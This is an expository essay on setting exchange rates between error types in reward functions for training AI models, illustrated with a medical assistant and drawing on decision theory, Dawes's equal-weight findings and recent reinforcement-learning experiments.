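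A choice can be rational without a complete ranking of the options. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes *optimization*, which requires choosing an option at least as good as every other, from *maximization*, which requires only that no other option is better. If A+ and B are incomparable and no other option is better than either, neither is optimal, but maximization permits choosing either one.

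A weight can also record a decision. A developer who writes "we count one omission as four padded passages" may be stating a policy rather than a fact about value. Wang notes that engineers tune the weights in self-driving cars so that the cars drive reliably, and that nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. Chang's view gives such decisions more standing, because when existing reasons don't settle a choice between options on a par, a person can create a new reason for one by committing to it.

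A fixed policy also prevents a series of permissible changes from making the model worse. Suppose the current model answers like A+. A new version answers like B, which isn't worse, so the developer adopts it. The next version answers like A, which isn't worse than B, so the developer adopts that too. The model is now worse than the one the developer started with. A fixed weight prevents this. The developer could also refuse any version that is worse than an earlier one, but would then have to keep the earlier results for comparison.

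Institutions do make trade-offs of this kind. Wang describes a study of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers over a wider area reduces differences between regions, but it takes more time and money and makes damage to the organ more likely. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, including one that ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. They reported deaths, regional differences and transport distances for each policy, and left the choice to policymakers. Each policy contains a definite trade-off, so adopting one settles the question in practice, but this doesn't show that a correct rate existed beforehand.

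None of these replies helps when making the trade-off is itself wrong. If patients are entitled not to be deceived, a developer can't make deception acceptable by recording a weight for it.

### Ranking answers only where the weights agree

The developer can keep all the weights that fit the firm judgments of the people consulted, called the *admissible weights*, instead of choosing one. One answer then ranks above another only if it does at least as well under every admissible weight and better under at least one. This ranking is a *partial order*, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked.

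Suppose the nurse is sure that one omission is at least as bad as two padded passages and no worse than six, but won't go further. The table adds two more answers to the diabetes question:

| Answer | Omissions | Padded passages | Penalty at a rate of 2 | Penalty at a rate of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| A+ | 1 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 12 | 36 |

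Each penalty is linear in the rate, so an answer that wins at both 2 and 6 also wins at every rate in between. A+ beats A at both rates. B beats both A and A+ at 2 but loses to both at 6, so it remains unranked against them, as in the nurse's judgments. D loses to every other answer, so the set of rates rules it out, although the Pareto method would keep it on the front because it has no padding.

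A+, B and C are left. Neither A+ nor B is better than C at every rate, so maximization permits C. A stricter rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, adapted to weights, permits only answers that are best under at least one weight in the set. That excludes C, because B is best up to a rate of 3.5 and A+ is best above it. A developer who likes compromises has a reason to prefer maximization.

Wang suggests building this into an AI system as a group of reward models with slightly different weights. If they all favour the same option, the system chooses it, and if they conflict, the system treats the choice as hard. Wang doesn't test the idea, but expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward. Someone also has to decide what the system does after a conflict. Asking a person is reasonable for an occasional decision about treatment, but Wang notes that a self-driving car that handed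 every hard choice to a person would be useless and dangerous.

Choosing the limits of the range is also difficult, because the nurse who couldn't name a single rate may not be able to say why the range should stop at 6 instead of 7. A wide range leaves more pairs unranked, while a narrow one requires the precision that the nurse refused to give.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention the option of giving each answer a range of values. This can lose information. In the example, A's penalty runs from 11 to 15 and A+'s from 10 to 14. If the developer ranks answers only when their ranges don't overlap, A+ no longer beats A, although its penalty is lower at every rate. Under this rule, the developer couldn't rank any of the ten pairs in the table.

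To use a partial order with GRPO, the developer could score each answer by the number of others in the group it beats, as with outranking, minus the number that beat it. A+ would score 2, B and C 1 each, A 0 and D −4. Training would favour A+ over B, even though the nurse didn't rank one above the other. If A weren't in the group, A+ and B would tie.

### Panels, separate models and omitted pairs

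The ecological economists Joan Martinez-Alier, Giuseppe Munda and John O'Neill proposed *weak comparability* in 1998 for decisions about the environment. They deny that a single value, such as money, can rank every option, but hold that people can still compare options rationally using several criteria. A developer could apply this by showing a panel of patients and clinicians the error counts for several finished models, without adding them up, and asking the panel to discuss which model to release. The panel can notice patterns that weights don't reflect, such as most of one model's omissions concerning the same drug. But it can't review millions of training answers, so the developer still needs a reward to train the models. A different panel might also choose a different model.

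The developer could instead train one model at a rate of 2 and another at 6, and let users choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour having many AI systems, each following standards that the people affected have agreed on for its role. Separate models would suit the patients and nurses who disagreed about omissions and padding. But the developer has to train and test every version, and users may choose badly, since a patient who picks the brief model won't know what it left out. User choice is also a poor way to set weights for errors that harm others, such as needless referrals that fill an emergency department.

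If training uses pairs of answers, the developer can leave out unranked pairs so that the model never learns from a comparison the nurse refused to make. In the example, this keeps five of the ten pairs: A+ over A, and each of the other four answers over D. Leaving out the rest discards half the data, including every pair that shows a close trade-off.

Training still sets an exchange rate even if the developer leaves pairs out. If the reward is a weighted sum, any rate above 1.8 fits the five remaining pairs. The model could treat one omission as being as bad as 3 padded passages or 300, depending on details of the training that nobody chose for this purpose. The developer can limit the rate by adding pairs just outside the nurse's range. For example, the nurse is sure that an answer with one omission is better than an otherwise identical answer with seven padded passages instead. Adding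 that pair keeps the rate below 7, but the exact rate still depends on the training.

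## When the choice of weights changes the result

One person may think an omission is as bad as two padded passages, while another thinks it is as bad as six. The developer has to settle the disagreement only if the two weights would lead to different models. Psychologists who studied prediction in the 1970s found that the choice of weights often makes little difference.

### Equal weights in prediction

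In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared several ways to predict an outcome from a set of scores. Regression found the weights that best fit past cases. Another method gave every score the same weight, and a third drew positive weights at random, 10,000 times for each outcome. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the outcome, where 1 would be perfect.

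| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat regression on two of the three outcomes. Regression did better on the outcome with the most data, 861 patients with 11 scores each, or about 78 patients per score. The grades came from 90 students with 10 scores each, or 9 students per score. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per score before its weights do better than equal ones on new cases.

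Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains why equal weights lose so little accuracy. Suppose k uncorrelated scores predict an outcome, and each score's best weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Using 0.5 for all of them reduces the share of the outcome's variance explained by k/48 on average. (Wainer printed k/96 because the calculation omits a division by the width of the interval.) With three scores, the best weights would explain 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights would explain about 6 percentage points less.

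These results hold only if the analyst knows whether a higher score is good or bad. The scores should not be negatively correlated, and they must be standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so equal weights here are not equal penalties per error.

### Why conflict between criteria matters

A short derivation shows how much depends on the correlation. Let X and Y be two standardized criteria with correlation r, and compare the totals X + Y and 3X + Y. Their covariance is 4 + 4r, and their variances are 2 + 2r and 10 + 6r, so the correlation between the totals is

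(4 + 4r) / √((2 + 2r)(10 + 6r))

The last column converts this into the share of pairs of answers that the two totals rank in opposite orders, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the totals | Pairs ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 15% |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 23% |
| −0.9 | 0.42 | 36% |

Tripling a weight changes few rankings when the criteria agree and many when they conflict. Dawes gives a similar example, in which the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 if X and Y are uncorrelated. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.8, the two totals are uncorrelated. If it is below −0.8, the totals are negatively correlated, so answers that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

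Training can push criteria toward this kind of conflict. Suppose an answer's accuracy score is g + t and its brevity score is g − t. Here g is general quality, which helps both scores, and t is a trade-off that raises one and lowers the other. If g and t vary independently with variances G and T, the correlation between the scores is

(G − T) / (G + T)

Early in training, some answers are clear and others are muddled, so most of the variation is in g. With G = 3T, the correlation between the two scores is 0.5. Any positive weights reward a higher g, so training makes muddled answers rarer. If G falls to T/3 while T stays the same, the correlation is −0.5, and at T/19 it is −0.9. By then the model has few ways left to improve both scores, and the weights determine which one it improves at the other's expense. Training can also reduce the variation in t, so the correlation doesn't always fall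 this way. A developer can check by correlating the two scores across different answers to the same prompt at several points in training.

The criteria also conflicted in a decision that Dawes presents as a success for equal weights. In the 1970s, officials in Denver couldn't agree on how to weight three properties of police bullets: how well they stopped an attacker, how likely they were to cause serious injury, and how likely they were to harm bystanders. Two researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet that did better than the standard one on stopping power and on injury, and the city adopted it.

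Much of this success came from having experts rate the bullets. Only eight were on the Pareto front, and any positive weights would have picked one of those eight. Among them, more stopping power always meant more harm, so the weights affected the final choice. Equal weights gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power, because the ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were counted separately even though they were almost perfectly correlated.

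Two totals can be highly correlated and still rank models differently. If each answer from the medical assistant has at most one missed referral and is either padded or not, single answers rank in the same order at every exchange rate above 1. If the errors are also independent and occur at their initial rates, the totals at exchange rates of 45 and 138 have a correlation above 0.99. But padding 60 more answers to prevent one missed referral improves the total at an exchange rate of 138 and worsens it at 45.

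### Experiments that change only the weights

In *CAREAgent*, Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of weights had a clear effect in training. Their 7-billion-parameter model reads patient records and writes clinical orders, such as prescriptions and tests. The reward scored each of format, reasoning and the final answer as +1 or −1. They compared three sets of weights using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the model omits an order from the reference list or adds one that isn't on it.

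| Weights on format, reasoning and answer | MedChain | Private hospital data | ClinicalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 29.99 | 23.24 | 28.29 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 30.36 | 22.74 | 27.86 |
| 1 : 6 : 3 | 29.57 | 22.93 | 27.69 |
| 1 : 3 : 6 | 31.75 | 23.75 | 31.86 |

Weights of 1:3:6 beat equal weights by 1.39, 1.01 and 4.00 points on the three datasets. With equal weights, reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse on two of them, so its benefit depended on the weights. Hou and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the format from example answers, and that too much weight on reasoning can produce arguments that look coherent but don't improve the orders.

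The results in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. The researchers trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, with separate scores for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. They compared equal weights with weights that counted one score three times as much as each of the others. They also ran the equal-weight reward twice, using two separately written programs for the same formula. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

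| Starting model | Weights | Syntax | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples | Equal, first program | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | Equal, second program | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | Triple on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Not fine-tuned | Equal, first program | 0.839 | 0.937 | 0.577 | 39 |
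| Not fine-tuned | Equal, second program | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 | 88 |

Tripling the weight on syntax seems to have made the syntax much worse. Rombach and colleagues conclude that emphasizing one score fails to improve it and can leave the model stuck producing a narrow range of poor outputs. But one of the equal-weight runs ended with almost the same three scores, and the other run with the same formula scored 0.175 higher on syntax. The model can apparently get stuck this way with equal weights too, and one training run per setting can't show how often each set of weights leads to it. Their significance tests can't show this either, because they measure variation between test cases, not between training runs.

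The conclusion also has an exception in the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. Tripling the weight on readability raised its readability score from 0.923 to 0.946 and lowered its syntax score from 0.888 to 0.812, as one would expect if the two conflict. Tripling the weight on syntax hardly changed its syntax score.

In other experiments, the choice of weights had little effect. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes its own rubric before answering, and the reward checks the answer against both that rubric and a reference rubric. Weighting the reference rubric and the model's own at 5:3, 1:1 and 3:5 gave scores of 57.10, 57.13 and 57.88, averaged across three tests of following instructions. Dropping either reward still gave 56.81 or better. The derivation predicts this if the two rewards mostly agree, which is likely because both measure whether the answer does what the user asked. Dropping a reward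 mattered more on a test with open-ended tasks, where the score was 50.12 with both, 47.77 with only the reference rubric and 43.02 with only the model's own.

Raising the weight on a criterion also doesn't guarantee better results on that criterion. *LatentWeave* (2026) uses a weighted reward to adjust a model's internal state for each question, without training the model. Raising the weight on correct answers from 0.40 to 0.70, while reducing the weight on the other three criteria, lowered accuracy by 0.70 and 0.85 points on two benchmarks. The differences are small, and changing the weights may affect this method differently from training. Still, in GDPO's experiment with length penalties, large changes in a weight could also have little effect.

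Small changes to other parts of the reward can matter more than the weights. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that slightly changing one of several reward models greatly changed a 72-billion-parameter model's results on safety and human-values benchmarks. A minor change to the training data also had a large effect. A developer who compares weights should therefore keep everything else fixed and repeat each run.

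### Choosing weights by a benchmark score

Many developers try several sets of weights and keep the one with the best benchmark score. This procedure adopts the benchmark's own weighting of errors. The F1 score in *CAREAgent*, for example, counts a missing order and an unnecessary one equally, whether the order is for emergency ventilation or routine nursing care, and it doesn't measure reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that 1 : 3 : 6 produces more matching orders, but a hospital that cares more about dangerous omissions might need different weights.

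*BalCapRL* shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter for image descriptions. The researchers varied the weight on precision and kept the other two fixed. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weight of 0 | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.2 | Weight of 0.3 | Weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCScore | 41.2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| CaptionQA | 73.6 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
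| CapArena | −13.8 | −3.8 | −5.8 | −12.0 | −10.0 |

Giving precision some weight improves the score on all three benchmarks, but the best weight is 0.2 on DCScore, 0.4 on CaptionQA and 0.1 on CapArena. A developer could average the three scores, but would then have to choose how much weight to give each benchmark.

A safety benchmark can mislead in the same way. When Loye and colleagues removed the criterion for safe inputs to tools, their agent's safety score rose from 84.1 to 90.3, but its score for using tools correctly fell from 79.5 to 75.7. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have set that criterion's weight to zero.

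Some researchers fit the weights directly to an outcome. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes weighted criteria for judging unfinished attempts at programming tasks. The model usually chose useful criteria but gave some minor ones too much weight. Dawes describes a similar pattern in people, who are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it. Yao and colleagues then fitted new weights to the results of software tests. On 3,410 pairs kept out of the fitting, the new weights matched the tests' ranking 72.88% of the time, up from 66.41%.

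That is an improvement if the goal is to pass the tests. But the fitted weights penalize a fault only to the extent that it predicts a failed test, so code that passes but is hard to maintain would still score well. For a medical assistant, the corresponding outcome would be harm to patients, which is much harder to observe than a failed test.

### Finding the break-even weight

Before collecting more opinions about a weight, a developer can calculate its *break-even* value, where the ranking of two options reverses. If one answer has four padded passages and another has one false statement, the break-even weight for a false statement is four times the weight of a padded passage. Someone who sets it at 5 times and someone who sets it at 50 both rank the padded answer higher.

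The same calculation works for finished models. Suppose that in every 100 answers, model L misses 1 referral and pads 70 answers, while model M misses 2 and pads 10. They make equally many false statements. If one missed referral is as bad as w padded answers, the remaining penalties are w + 70 for L and 2w + 10 for M. These are equal at

w = 60

The patient in the group vote had an exchange rate of 45 and would choose M. The clinician, with a rate of 138, would clearly choose L. The product manager, with a rate of 63, would also choose L, but that rate is so close to 60 that a slightly different vote would reverse the choice.

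The break-even weight also depends on how well the developer knows the error rates. A sample of 100 answers from each model is too small to distinguish a 1% rate of missed referrals from a 2% rate. Even with 10,000 answers from each, the 95% confidence interval for the break-even weight would run from about 45 to 90. In this case, the developer may learn more by testing the models on more emergencies than by asking the product manager to refine the figure of 63.

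### Sampling the disputed weights

With more models and several disputed weights, a developer can draw many sets of weights at random and count how often each model comes out best. This is the basic idea of *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, which Risto Lahdelma, Joonas Hokkanen and Pekka Salminen introduced in 1998. A model's share of first places is its *acceptability index*. The method can also report the average of the weights that put a model first, which describes the priorities of a typical person who would choose it.

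Suppose the developer adds model N, which makes fewer false statements than L and M. In the group vote, one missed referral counted as much as 45 to 138 padded answers, and one false statement counted as much as 10 to 29 padded answers. The fifth column uses rates drawn independently and uniformly, each from its own range. The last column uses random blends of the three people's penalties.

| Model | Missed referrals | False statements | Padded answers | Best, with independent draws | Best, with blends |
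|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 4 | 70 | 73% | 71% |
| M | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4% | 29% |
| N | 2 | 2 | 40 | 23% | 0% |

Model N is best in almost a quarter of the independent draws, but it isn't best for any of the three people or for any blend of their views. It is best only when the penalty is high for false statements and low for missed referrals, and nobody in the group chose that combination. Those who minded padding least gave higher rates for both of the other errors. Independent draws don't reflect this pattern, and they make Model M look almost irrelevant even though it is the patient's first choice.

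The developer should therefore sample from sets of weights that people actually hold, or from blends of them. The 71% still depends on how the developer draws the blends, so it isn't the probability that L is the right choice, and a patient who prefers M hasn't made a mistake. The analysis is most useful when one model wins under almost all the sampled weights, because the group can stop arguing about them.

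These calculations compare models that already exist. To find out whether a disputed weight matters in training, the developer has to train at least one model, and preferably several, at each end of the range. If the models trained at 45 and 138 have similar error rates, either weight will do. If the error rates differ, the developer can show the group both alternatives.

### Reporting each error rate

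If a developer publishes only a weighted total, people with other priorities can't check the choice. A hospital that has the error counts for L, M and N can quickly apply its own weights.

Separate rates also reveal changes that an average hides. *ProSR* (2026) trains models to reason about space in images. When the researchers halved one of two reward weights, a diagnostic measure of faulty reasoning rose about elevenfold, from 0.0017 to 0.0186, while the average benchmark score fell by only half a point. The average stayed between 68.5 and 69.3 when they halved or doubled either weight, and they describe the method as reasonably stable over this range.

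The report should include failures that the scores leave out. Rombach and colleagues scored quality only for valid diagrams. When they tripled the weight on faithfulness, the fine-tuned Llama model's faithfulness score fell only from 0.594 to 0.564, but the number of valid diagrams fell from 102 out of 105 to 38.
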